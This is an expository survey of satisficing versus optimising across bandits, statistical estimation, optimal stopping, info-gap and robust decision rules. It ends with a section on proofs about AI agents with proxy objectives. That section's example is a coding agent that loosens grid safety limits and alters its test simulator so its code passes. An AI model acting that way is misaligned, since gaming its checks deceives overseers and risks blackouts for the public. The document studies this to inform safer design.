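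*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) used data from a *New Yorker* caption contest in which readers voted on whether each of 9,061 captions was funny. In the paper's simulation, a standard method needed several million votes to certify that a caption was within about 0.32 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's new method settled on good captions far sooner but could not certify them, because proving that a caption is close to the best requires trying every caption. A learner that only has to reach a fixed score can avoid this requirement.

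If no option meets the target, satisficing no longer saves trials. The learner must test every option for long enough to reject it, which Li and Cheung describe as closely related to finding the best. Options near the target also take longer to judge, because the number of trials grows with the inverse square of an option's distance from the target. An option 0.01 above the target takes 100 times as many trials as one 0.1 above it. A satisficer whose target is only just below the best option can therefore need as much information as an optimiser.

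The learner often earns the payoffs while still learning. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) shows that for a learner who wants the best option, the total loss compared with always choosing it grows with the logarithm of the number of trials. Feng, Ma and Zhu count only the shortfall below a target in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024). They show that if some option exceeds the target, the expected total shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long the learner continues. This limit rises as the target approaches the best option's payoff.

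Part of that advantage comes from the scoring. A satisficer who settles on an option 0.05 per trial worse than the best may record no shortfall, but earns 50 units less than the best option would over 1,000 trials and 500 less over 10,000. If conditions stay the same for long enough, the gain from learning which option is best exceeds the payoff lost while learning.

Searching for the best option may not be worthwhile when time is short. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) describes a case with an unlimited supply of options, where searching for the best is hopeless but searching for a satisfactory one is useful. This would apply, for example, if one option in ten were satisfactory, one in 100,000 were the best, and the learner had about 1,000 trials.

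Feng and colleagues also looked at rare bad outcomes. Methods that seek the best option and have very low average losses run an appreciable risk of very large ones, as does the forest designed for the highest average yield. When the target is attainable, one of their satisficing methods has both a low average shortfall and a low risk of a very large one.

### Ten uncertain quantities

A retailer with ten products may need to know how likely different combinations of demand are, not just the average demand for each product. The simplest estimate is the sales record, with every past week treated as equally likely to recur. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, calculated how quickly such a record approaches the true distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one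 distribution into the other.

Suppose the record holds N independent observations of d quantities, where d is at least 3 and extreme values are sufficiently rare. The chance that the distance exceeds x, for any x up to 1, is at most

C × exp(−c × N × x^d),

where C and c do not depend on N or x. To halve x at the same confidence, the retailer must keep N × x^d constant, which takes 2^d times as much data. That means 8 times as much for three quantities, 1,024 times for ten and more than a million times for twenty. For a single quantity, the exponent is 2 and the factor is only 4.

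Long, Sim and Zhou (2021) point out in *Robust Satisficing* that a planner who works week by week gets at most 52 observations from a year of records. If one year of data left a certain error for ten products, halving that error would take 1,024 years of data.

The record improves this slowly because the number of regions it has to cover grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Halving the range of one quantity gives two boxes, but halving the ranges of ten gives 1,024, and the record contains no information about boxes in which no observation has fallen. Fournier and Guillin use this kind of argument to show that the record does improve this slowly when the quantities are spread evenly over their range.

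Other distributions are easier to learn. If the quantities can take only two combinations of values, four times as much data halves the error, however many quantities there are. A planner who assumes a bell curve needs to estimate only 65 numbers for ten products (ten averages, ten variances and 45 correlations), and the errors in those estimates also halve with four times the data. The planner therefore needs centuries less of records, but the plan depends on the assumption.

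Long and colleagues expect the general bound to be loose and note that planners do not usually use it to decide how much error to allow for. Planners prefer cross-validation, which tests a design on data held back from the calculation, but this is difficult when there is little data.

An optimiser may not need the full distribution either. A retailer with a fixed list of stock plans can test all of them on the same sales record. The number of weeks of sales data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans, so with a 5 per cent chance of error, comparing 1,000 plans takes less than twice as many weeks as comparing 10. An optimiser needs much more data when it can adjust a design to every detail of how the quantities vary together, as a portfolio optimiser does when it sets the weights on hundreds of shares.

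A satisficer with one plan has even less to estimate. If the plan met its target in 90 per cent of 52 independent weeks, the standard error of that figure is about 4 percentage points, whether the retailer sells ten products or a thousand. Like all the results above, this assumes that future weeks will be like past ones.

### A quantity that drifts

When conditions change, old data become misleading, so a longer record may not help. Suppose a quantity changes by a random amount with variance 1 each period, and each period's measurement of it has an error with variance 100. An analyst estimates the quantity's current level by averaging the last n measurements.

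The measurement errors contribute 100/n to the variance of the estimate. The average also lags behind the true level. Only the newest measurement includes the latest change, so the average misses (n − 1)/n of that change. It misses (n − 2)/n of the change before, and so on. The squares of these fractions add up to (n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n), or roughly n/3. The total error variance is therefore about

100/n + n/3.

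Lengthening the window reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when n² = 300, so the best window is about 17 periods. The error variance is then about 11.5, or 11.1 if the second term isn't rounded to n/3.

Using more of the record makes the estimate worse. An average over 100 periods has an error variance of about 34, and an average over 300 periods is no better than the latest measurement alone. If the level never changed, averaging 100 measurements would reduce the variance to 1, and averaging 10,000 would reduce it to 0.01.

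The analyst can do a little better by giving recent measurements more weight. The Kalman filter, which calculates the best possible weights, reduces the error variance to 9.5. If the changes and errors follow bell curves, no other method can do better, however long the record.

This limits what an optimiser can achieve. If two options drift independently in this way and one is currently better by 1, an analyst who compares their 17-period averages picks the better one only about 58 per cent of the time. Picking the wrong one reduces the result by only 1 per period, but the optimiser may have given up a margin for an advantage that doesn't exist. A satisficer who requires a margin can manage with the same poor data, because an option 10 above the target exceeds it by about three standard errors.

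The best window also depends on how fast the level drifts, which the analyst has to estimate. In this example, doubling or halving the ideal window length increases the error variance by about a quarter. But if the level moves steadily in one direction, doubling the window adds about 67 per cent and halving it about 42 per cent. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) finds the same asymmetry in a more elaborate method, where underestimating a steady drift does more harm than overestimating it.

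Some recent methods use the data to set the window's length. *Adaptive Derivative Estimation via Stein's Unbiased Risk* (2026) describes methods that lengthen the window until they detect significant bias. In *Online Learning for Autoregressive Multilayer Stochastic Block Models under Stationarity and Non-Stationarity* (2026), the window shrinks after substantial drift or a sudden change and grows again when conditions are stable. Such methods spare the analyst from guessing the rate of drift, but in the example above they could not reduce the error variance below 9.5.

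### When to stop looking

Simon's house seller had a deadline, so the minimum acceptable price changed from day to day. A seller with no deadline, who pays a fixed cost c to see each new offer, can keep the same minimum throughout. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter, derives the best rule for this seller when offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the seller already has an offer of v, a new offer of x improves on it by x − v when x is higher, and by nothing otherwise. The expected improvement is (1 − v)²/2. One more look is worth its cost as long as this is greater than c, so the seller should accept any offer of at least

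v = 1 − √(2c).

If each offer costs 0.02 to see, the seller's threshold for accepting one is 0.8. On average, the seller sees five offers and accepts one worth 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after costs. If the cost rises to 0.08 per offer, the threshold falls to 0.6 and the average number of offers falls to 2.5. The rule is the same whether or not the seller can go back to an earlier offer.

Taking the first offer above a threshold is therefore optimal here, and the threshold falls as information becomes more expensive. But the formula works only for a seller who knows the distribution of offers. If no offer exceeds 0.7, a seller who insists on 0.8 will keep paying for new offers forever. If offers are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the same seller ends up with about 1.37 on average after costs, whereas the best threshold would bring 1.72. Simon's seller, who lowers the threshold when good offers are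 scarce, would avoid searching forever, though not necessarily get the best price.

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested whether people search in this way. They asked students at New York University to choose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written in words as a calculation with three or seven additions and subtractions. The students knew the distribution of the amounts and received the value of some of their choices. With no time limit, they failed to choose the best option 38 per cent of the time, and their choices were worth an average of $3.12 less than the best option. With 40 options and the longer calculations, they failed to choose the best one 65 per cent of the time.

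To see how the students searched, Caplin and colleagues ran a version in which the payment depended on the option selected at a random, undisclosed moment within two minutes. This gave the students a reason to switch their selection whenever they found a better option. Most of them examined the options one by one and stopped when they found a satisfactory amount. A fixed threshold for each type of round accounted for about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue when the calculations were short and 78 per cent when they were long. Random behaviour would have matched the threshold 50 per cent of the time.

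The students' thresholds only partly matched the optimal ones. They were lower for long calculations, as the theory predicts when each look takes more effort. But for short calculations, they rose from about $9.50 with 10 options to $15.50 with 40, although the optimal threshold doesn't depend on the number of options. The optimal threshold also falls during each two-minute round, as further search becomes less likely to affect the payment, but Caplin and colleagues found no sign that the students' thresholds did. They suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, as Simon had proposed. In an eye-tracking experiment with time pressure, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) also found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

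### Deciding how much to find out

A seller who doesn't know the distribution of offers could study past sales before setting a threshold. The number worth studying depends on how much the results are likely to change the threshold. The seller could investigate that too, but at a further cost. Each decision about how much information to gather raises another, so nobody can optimise all of them.

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock describes a related difficulty for robots that plan their own actions. An office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices, and delivering it to office 1 has the higher expected value. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery may be better than delivering it to office 1 alone. Adding the recharge to the office 1 plan reverses the ranking again, and this can go on with other tasks. Pollock concludes that outside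 toy problems, searching for the optimal plan is intractable and "optimal" is not well defined. His robot would instead make plans of limited scope.

One way to stop the regress is to treat the next step as the last. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, tested a model in which people decide whether to keep searching as if they had only one more chance. In their more complex experiment, where the researchers could not compute the optimal choices, the model predicted subjects' overall behaviour. For the seller who knows the distribution, this shortcut gives the optimal threshold, because it compares the cost of one more look with the expected improvement.

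The regress also affects satisficers, because they have to choose a target. Some targets come from outside the problem, like the traveller's 10:30 deadline, and need no further study. When no target is given, a satisficer has to decide how much effort to put into setting one, just as an optimiser has to decide how much to put into the search.

### False reports and reacting opponents

More data reduces random errors but not deliberate ones. Suppose a buyer compares 100 suppliers by test score. Ninety-nine sell products worth 0, and their scores have a standard error of 1. The other supplier sells a harmful product and fakes a score of 3. A buyer who picks the highest score chooses the harmful product 87 per cent of the time. A buyer who checks the suppliers in random order and takes the first score above 1 chooses it about 6 per cent of the time.

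The satisficer is safer only when the order is random. If the dishonest supplier can get to the top of the list, the satisficer chooses the fake every time, even if its score is just above 1. Choosing the highest score at least does not depend on the order.

An opponent can also react to the measurements. If a supplier knows that the buyer watches a 17-period average, it can deliver good products until the average is reassuring and then cut quality. If quality falls by 10, the average falls by only 0.6 in the first period and takes 17 periods to reflect the whole drop. A longer record lengthens this delay for optimisers and satisficers alike, so unannounced checks of current quality would help more.

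### Cheaper measurement and computing

In the search example, satisficing and optimising converge as the cost of a look falls. Reducing that cost from 0.02 to 0.005 raises the seller's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, and the threshold approaches 1 as the cost approaches zero.

Cheaper sensors also help when a quantity drifts. Averaging four measurements per period instead of one cuts the noise variance from 100 to 25 and the lowest achievable error variance from 9.5 to 4.5.

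Cheaper computing helps mainly when the model is already good. Long and colleagues note that a planner who knows how the data are generated can simulate as many samples as needed, but one with only historical records cannot. Known structure can also reduce the number of measurements needed. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson give the example of a list that is all 1s up to some point and all 0s after it. A learner who knows this can find the change in a list of a million items with about 20 measurements, by repeatedly halving the range. Without that knowledge, the learner has to check every item.

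Lower costs can also lead an optimiser to consider more options, which makes the optimiser's curse worse. Going from 10 projects to 100 raises the average overestimate from 1.54 to 2.51 if each estimate is as accurate as before. To keep it at 1.54, the company would need about 2.7 times as many measurements per project, or about 27 times as many in total.

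## Decision rules that seek a good-enough result, and the dispute over them

Some decisions cannot wait for better data. A town planning its sea defences for 2100 faces deep uncertainty, which means the evidence does not settle which probabilities to use. Several groups of researchers have proposed rules for choosing an option that still gives a good-enough result if the estimates are wrong. Critics object that these rules are old worst-case methods under a new name, or that they depend on unstated probabilities.

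### How wrong an estimate can be

The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory, which puts robust satisficing into mathematical form. It starts from a best estimate, a target and a measure of how far the truth might lie from the estimate. In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, he defines an option's robustness as the largest error in the estimate at which the option is still certain to meet the target. The rule is to choose the most robust option. It requires no probabilities or upper limit on the error.

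Suppose a farmer is choosing between two varieties of wheat. If rainfall matches the forecast, variety A will yield 10 tonnes per hectare and variety B will yield 8. For every 100 millimetres of rain below the forecast, A loses 4 tonnes and B loses 1. Extra rain makes no difference to either. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, gives a formula for simple choices like this:

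robustness = (estimated value − target) / (loss per unit of error).

If the farmer needs 9 tonnes, only A qualifies, with a robustness of 0.25, which means it can tolerate a rain shortfall of 25 millimetres. If 7 tonnes is enough, B ranks higher, with a robustness of 1.0 against 0.75 for A. The ranking changes at a target of 7.33 tonnes, where both varieties tolerate a shortfall of 67 millimetres. A farmer who trusts the forecast and maximises yield plants A whatever the target.

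No option has any robustness at its own predicted score. A yields 10 tonnes only if all the forecast rain falls, so its robustness at a target of 10 is zero, as is B's at a target of 8. Ben-Haim concludes that satisficing is more robust than optimising. The result is a good reason not to rely on a predicted maximum, but it doesn't show that the option with the highest estimate is fragile. A farmer who plants A and needs only 7 tonnes can still get them with 75 millimetres less rain than forecast. Another option is more robust than the one with the highest estimate only if it is less sensitive to error and the target is low enough.

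### When the more robust option is likelier to succeed

With a target of 7 tonnes, B succeeds in every season that A does, and also in seasons when the shortfall is between 75 and 100 millimetres. B is therefore at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities of rain. Ben-Haim proves that this holds whenever three conditions are met: the outcome depends on one uncertain number, no change in that number helps one option while harming another, and the choice of option affects neither the real probabilities nor the assumed range of errors.

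Many uncertain quantities can count as one if they affect the outcome only through a total, such as the return on a portfolio. The range of possible totals then depends on which shares the investor buys, so the theorem also needs a condition Ben-Haim calls coherence. Roughly, options that are more exposed to error according to the info-gap model must also be more exposed in reality. He shows that this holds for returns that follow a bell curve if the model uses their true averages and covariances, and still holds if those figures are somewhat wrong. An optimiser would need the same figures, though not necessarily with the same accuracy.

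The lecture notes also cover a case in which each option has its own source of error. Suppose drought threatens A, a fungus threatens B, and the typical errors in their estimated yields are 4 tonnes and 1 tonne. If the two errors have the same distribution after the farmer divides each by its typical size, the more robust variety is again more likely to succeed. If that distribution is a bell curve, A has a 77 per cent chance of reaching 7 tonnes and B has 84 per cent. The farmer doesn't need to know that it is a bell curve, but does need to know the relative size of the errors. If B's typical error is really 1.5 tonnes, its chance of success is only 75 per cent, which is lower than A's.

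Ben-Haim accepts that when none of these conditions holds, the more robust option may be less likely to succeed. He suggests that people and animals can find a suitable model by trial and error, because those with a coherent model survive more often. That could work for a farmer who can learn from many harvests, but not for a town that builds one sea wall.

### Is info-gap a worst-case rule?

Moshe Sniedovich, an Australian operations researcher, has criticised info-gap for many years. Sniedovich (2022) traces his objections to a report he wrote in 2006 and recalls that Ben-Haim attended two of his lectures about them in 2007.

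One of his objections is that the theory is not new. According to *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, the theory's measure of robustness is a simple instance of the worst-case model that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. It is also equivalent to the "radius of stability", an established measure of how far a system can move from its normal state before it becomes unstable.

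The wheat example shows how close the two rules are. A farmer who uses minimax first chooses a range of errors, then picks the variety with the best worst case. For shortfalls of up to 50 millimetres, that is A, which yields at least 8 tonnes, against 7.5 for B. For shortfalls of up to 100 millimetres, it is B, which yields at least 7 tonnes, against 6 for A. The choice changes at 67 millimetres, as does the info-gap ranking.

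Ben-Haim agrees that an outside observer can always describe a choice made by one rule as a choice made by the other, but he argues that the rules still differ for the person deciding. Suppose the farmer thinks the rain could fall short by 100 millimetres but needs 9 tonnes to repay a loan. Using minimax, the farmer would choose B, which guarantees 7 tonnes but makes default certain. Using info-gap, the farmer would choose A, which yields enough to repay the loan if the shortfall is no more than 25 millimetres. Which rule is more useful therefore depends on whether the farmer knows more about how far the rain could fall short or about the yield needed.

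### The problem of a poor estimate

An info-gap analysis tests an option against larger and larger errors in the estimate and stops when the option first fails. In *Robust decision making in the face of severe uncertainty*, Sniedovich argues that under severe uncertainty the estimate may be no better than a wild guess, so results near it are a poor guide to how the option performs across all the possibilities.

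Sniedovich's example has two options that depend on an unknown number u, which the decision maker estimates at 0. The first option meets its target when 1 + 6u² − 6|u| ≥ 0, and the second when 0.2 − 4u² ≥ 0. (His page has |u| instead of 6|u|, but with that formula the first option would never fail.) The first option fails only when |u| is between about 0.21 and 0.79, while the second fails whenever |u| is more than about 0.22. Info-gap ranks the second option higher because its nearest failure is slightly farther from the estimate, even though the first succeeds at almost every possible value of u.

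Ben-Haim's main theorem does not apply here, because the first option gets worse and then better as u moves away from zero. His lecture notes include a corollary that drops this restriction, and the example contradicts it. When larger errors only make things worse, a bad estimate does less harm. If the rain forecast is 50 millimetres too high, each variety tolerates a shortfall 50 millimetres smaller, measured from the corrected forecast, but B still tolerates 25 millimetres more than A at a target of 7 tonnes.

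The way the decision maker measures error can also change which option the rule favours. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger making this point. If the farmer measures errors as a percentage of each estimated yield instead of in millimetres of rain, A tolerates an error of 30 per cent at a target of 7 tonnes and B only 12.5 per cent. The option with the highest estimate is then the most robust at every target, so the rule always makes the same choice as optimising. Info-gap favours B only because the farmer knows that B is less sensitive to drought.

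### Limiting how badly a plan misses its target

Info-gap also ignores how far an option falls short once it fails. Long and colleagues take this into account in their model of robust satisficing. The planner first finds the lowest average cost achievable on past data and then sets a somewhat higher acceptable cost, τ. The model looks for the plan with the smallest k that satisfies

expected cost − τ ≤ k × (distance from the data)

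for every possible probability distribution. The distance is usually the Wasserstein distance between that distribution and the recorded one. A small k means that the cost can exceed the target by only a little for each unit of distance. Long and colleagues call the smallest such k for a given plan its fragility.

The two measures can give different results for the wheat. If rainfall could be up to 200 millimetres below the forecast, and the farmer treats the forecast as the only data point, fragility is the largest wheat shortfall in tonnes per 100 millimetres of missing rain.

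| Target (tonnes) | Info-gap robustness of A | Info-gap robustness of B | Fragility of A | Fragility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25 mm | 0 | 3.5 | infinite |
| 7.6 | 60 mm | 40 mm | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 75 mm | 100 mm | 2.5 | 0.5 |

At a target of 7.6 tonnes, info-gap favours A because B misses the target first. The model of Long and colleagues favours B because B never misses by much. If rainfall is 200 millimetres short, A yields 2 tonnes and B yields 6.

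Long and colleagues show that their measure is the only kind that satisfies five conditions, apart from some technical requirements. Each condition concerns the overrun, meaning the cost minus the target:

- If one plan's overrun is always at least as large as another's, it is at least as fragile.
- Multiplying every overrun by a number multiplies the fragility by the same number.
- Two plans together are no more fragile than the sum of their separate fragilities.
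- A plan that never exceeds the target has zero fragility.
- A plan that exceeds the target on average in the past data has infinite fragility.

The third condition favours diversification, and the last rules out plans that fail even if the future resembles the past. The fourth reflects a satisficer's priorities, since a plan gains nothing by staying far below the target instead of just below it. Someone who cares about further savings would reject that condition, so the proof doesn't show that everyone should use the measure.

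### How this differs from robust optimisation

Robust optimisation protects only against the set of possibilities the planner specifies. Long and colleagues think most planners would find it easier to name an acceptable cost than the size of such a set. Their model allows some overrun of that cost even when conditions are close to the data, in exchange for protection when conditions are farther from it.

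In one of their examples, a company stocks several locations. Suppose the company expects no demand for a spare part at any of its ten depots, but each depot could need up to 10. Stocking a part in advance costs 1, delivering one in an emergency costs 2, and the depots cannot share stock. A robust optimiser who allows for a total demand of up to 40 parts stocks nothing, because in the worst case four depots need 10 parts each, and most of any stock spread across the ten depots would be in the wrong place.

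With an acceptable cost of 20, the robust satisficing model puts two parts in each depot.

| Demand | Cost with no stock | Cost with two parts per depot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| 10 parts at each of four depots | 80 | 84 |
| 4 parts at every depot | 80 | 60 |
| 10 parts at every depot | 200 | 180 |

The robust optimiser's plan does better in the case it was designed for and when there is no demand, but worse when demand is spread out or larger than expected. Long and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the set of possibilities. A different set can lead to the opposite plan: a robust optimiser who allowed for the full 100 parts would stock all of them and pay 100 whatever happened.

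Their model still depends on optimisation. The planner has to find the cheapest plan on the data, set a target relative to it, and then search for the least fragile plan that meets the target. Their simulations suggest that this method reduces the disappointment caused by the optimiser's curse.

Sim, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, extended the approach to decisions based on predictions. A shop might predict sales from prices using a regression, a formula fitted to past data. The forecast can be wrong because sales vary around the prediction or because the formula has the wrong coefficients. The method first uses the regression's past errors to estimate how sales might vary, sets a target relative to the best predicted result and finds the lowest achievable fragility. It then sets a less ambitious "guarding" target and looks for the decision that wrong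 coefficients affect least, while keeping fragility at or below the level already found. In case studies with real data, the method performed notably better than simply optimising on the prediction when data were scarce.

### Testing policies across many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making around 2000. It uses computers to test policies in many possible futures, instead of measuring errors around one estimate. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe an early study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two.

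Robalino and Lempert simulated an economy in which many different consumers and firms choose how to use energy. They knew some of the model's inputs accurately, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, but had only a plausible range for others. A search program selected 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the full range. To simplify the comparison, they then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and held the rest at their averages.

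In each future, they measured a policy's regret, which is how much worse it performs than the best policy for that future. A robust policy has low regret in most futures. They found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and if the new technologies became cheaper with scale or people learned about them by using them. The combined policy was the better choice when the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy behaves in these ways were both moderate or high.

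Analysts using this method also search the full range of inputs for futures in which the recommended policy does badly, then revise the policy or repeat the analysis. Much of the method's value may come from this search, which is useful whichever decision rule the government prefers. RAND researchers sometimes describe the method as a way to frame decisions, not to make them. But they have also said that robustness and satisficing are particularly suitable criteria under deep uncertainty, the claim that Mogensen and Thorstad examine.

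### Does robustness hide probabilities?

Schwartz and colleagues claim that a decision maker can compare how robust options are without using any probabilities. Their example is a student who wants to study field biology and is choosing between a college with three field biologists and another with one. The first college is the more robust choice because more of its field biologists can leave before it becomes unsatisfactory. The student can work this out without estimating the chance that anyone will leave.

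This reasoning treats a departure as an equally large change at both colleges. If all three biologists at the first college are about to retire and the one at the second has just arrived, the student should probably choose the second. The student can change the measure to reflect this, but only with information about which departures are more likely.

In another entry in the same series, *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich disputes Schwartz and colleagues' suggestion that info-gap finds the option that works in the widest range of conditions. He argues that it measures only the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure. Rules that consider the whole range go back at least to 1972. But such a rule must measure how much of the range each option covers, and Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that this measurement relies on hidden probabilities.

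Suppose a policy is satisfactory in 70 of 100 simulated futures. Ranking policies by that count gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of success, assuming all 100 futures are equally likely. If the analyst had sampled more futures with high economic growth, both the count and the implied probability would change.

Counting probability distributions instead of futures leads to a similar problem. If three climate models put the chance of severe drought at 10, 20 and 60 per cent, an analyst who treats each model as equally likely to be right is implicitly assuming a 30 per cent chance, and could have used that figure to maximise expected value.

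Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a solution. When the evidence is too weak to support any single probability, the whole set of three figures describes what the evidence supports, and there is no one correct figure among them for the analyst to find. A measure of how much of the set favours a policy is therefore not the probability that the policy is right.

They aren't sure this will persuade everyone. Researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that a true value exists. The answer also fails for futures, which the RAND method usually counts, because exactly one future will happen. A rule that measures distance from an estimate avoids this problem but is open to Sniedovich's objection about poor estimates.

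### Why not choose the option that is most often best?

A decision maker could seek robustness without satisficing. In the 1960s, Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of possible probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to plurality voting, with each distribution counting as one vote for the option that is best under it. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, with each distribution counting as a vote for every option that is good enough under it.

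Suppose a combination of tax and subsidy does best under 60 per cent of the distributions, and a tax alone does best under the other 40 per cent. The combination wins under both plurality and approval voting. Officials then split it into two versions, one with a more generous subsidy, and each does best under half of those 60 per cent. Under plurality voting, the tax now wins with 40 per cent of the votes, against 30 per cent for each version. Both versions can still get 60 per cent under approval voting, because when one is good enough under a distribution, the other usually is too.

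Vote-splitting matters here because analysts can divide almost any policy into many similar versions. The choice between a tax and a subsidy should not depend on how many versions of the subsidy are listed.

Approval voting avoids this problem only if the standard for approval is fixed, and regret depends on the best option available. Suppose policy P has acceptably low regret in four of seven futures, and policy Q in the other three, so P wins. Officials then add policy R, which is far better than P in two of P's four futures and poor in all the others. P and R now have acceptably low regret in two futures each, so Q wins with three, although neither P nor Q has changed.

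Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute target over the regret measure common in the RAND method. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe, because if the planet became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret.

Their argument shows an advantage over Starr's rule, but not over every alternative. They acknowledge that other voting systems that use no threshold may be better than both. One such system averages the scores that the distributions give each option, which amounts to maximising expected value with equal weights. Averaging avoids a weakness of approval voting, which treats a narrow miss and a disaster as equally bad. Long and colleagues' model addresses the same weakness by limiting the size of the miss.

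### Putting a price on failure

Supporters of expected utility say that a decision maker who fears bad outcomes should include them in the objective. On climate policy, the philosopher John Broome advises governments to "stick with expected value theory" and make the best estimates they can (quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad). According to Sniedovich's page, a committee reviewing a US government report on climate uncertainty in 2007 suggested that the report's concept of robustness might just be "a matter of a poorly defined utility function".

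Suppose rainfall follows a bell curve centred on the forecast, with a standard deviation of 100 millimetres. Because extra rain doesn't help, the average yield is 8.4 tonnes for A and 7.6 for B. A farmer who cares only about average yield plants A. But A falls below 7 tonnes in 23 per cent of seasons, compared with 16 per cent for B. If each season below 7 tonnes harms the farmer as much as losing more than about 12 tonnes per hectare, B is better.

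This calculation gives the price at which the farmer should switch, which a fixed target cannot do. It also counts the extra grain that A produces in good years. The risk-averse forester gained protection against large fires in a similar way. If the probabilities and costs are roughly right, this approach needs no separate rule for robustness.

Schwartz and colleagues reply that an objective adjusted for risk still depends on estimates, including how much the rain varies. They would set a target for the adjusted objective and choose the option that still meets it under the largest errors in those estimates. A critic could then ask about errors in the robustness calculation, and repeat the question for every further correction. Schwartz and colleagues stop after one round and accept that people must at some point judge what they know and what they don't.

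According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the main worry behind the RAND approach is that a policy that is best on someone's best guess could be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. An expected-utility maximiser can check for this by repeating the calculation with different probabilities, as Robalino and Lempert did. If the same option comes out best every time, the dispute has no practical consequences. If not, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each set of probabilities, and the two sides disagree about whether rough weights are better than none.

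A track record might settle the dispute over robust satisficing for decisions that people make often. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet seen the results of policies whose effects last a century, so the case for using robust satisficing there has to rest mainly on argument.

Robustness is least controversial as a tie-breaker. Schwartz and colleagues observe that several options often have nearly the same estimated value, with differences much smaller than the errors in the estimates. Choosing the most robust of these gives up little expected value.

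### Who sets the target

Info-gap takes the target as given. Sniedovich complains in his 2010 review that this leaves out the hardest part, because a higher target means less robustness and nobody can sensibly choose a target without knowing how much robustness they would lose. Lowering the farmer's target from 7.5 tonnes to 7.2 changes the choice from variety A to variety B, so an adviser who prefers one variety could get it chosen by suggesting a suitable target.

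Showing the farmer the robustness of both varieties at every target would make such a manipulation easier to spot, and would reveal that the choice changes at a target of 7.33 tonnes. But the farmer would still have to choose between a higher yield and more protection against drought, which is the kind of trade-off that a utility function expresses.

Long and colleagues suggest setting the target as a proportion of the best cost on past data, or choosing it by cross-validation when there is enough data. In the RAND method, a robust policy is one with "small regret", but according to Mogensen and Thorstad, its developers don't say what counts as small, so users presumably decide for themselves.

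The choice is even harder when a decision affects people with different needs. A sea wall that meets the town treasurer's cost target may not meet the safety target of the people who live behind it. A robustness calculation can show how much protection each target provides, but not whose target should count.

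## Proofs about AI agents that limit how hard they optimise

People who design AI agents often cannot write down everything they want, so they give the agent a proxy objective. Several researchers have proved results about what a capable agent does with such an objective, and about agents that deliberately stop short of the highest score.

### Why a capable agent can do worse than a useless one

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy model a designer who assigns every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent never sees these values. It has a proxy objective that scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes this objective before the agent learns anything about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment responds to each plan and chooses the plan with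 the highest expected proxy score.

They compare the result with two baselines. The higher one is the best an agent could do with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the value of the outcome when a fully capable agent maximises a score unrelated to the designer's wishes. A robot run by that agent might change the world beyond recognition.

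Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold between these baselines, so a catastrophe in their sense leaves the designer worse off than having no working agent.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits so that there are fewer outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get even one change to the code accepted. The designer can correct this flaw in the score after noticing it, but cannot list every such flaw in advance.

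### How much the designer would have to specify

The main theorem sets a minimum on the information about the designer's values that the proxy must carry if the agent is to avoid catastrophe. In bits, the minimum is D/a, where

D = t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

Here t is the catastrophe threshold and b is the lower baseline plus an allowance for how much the true value varies there. The number a is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it aimed for that outcome.

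A simplified version of the model, which needs no allowance for variation, shows why the formula divides by a. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. A proxy that identifies only one safe outcome is almost useless, because the agent probably cannot reach that outcome and will move on to whatever the proxy ranks next. The proxy therefore has to list about 1,000 safe outcomes. If the agent must end up safe at least half the time, D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, which a designer could supply in a paragraph.

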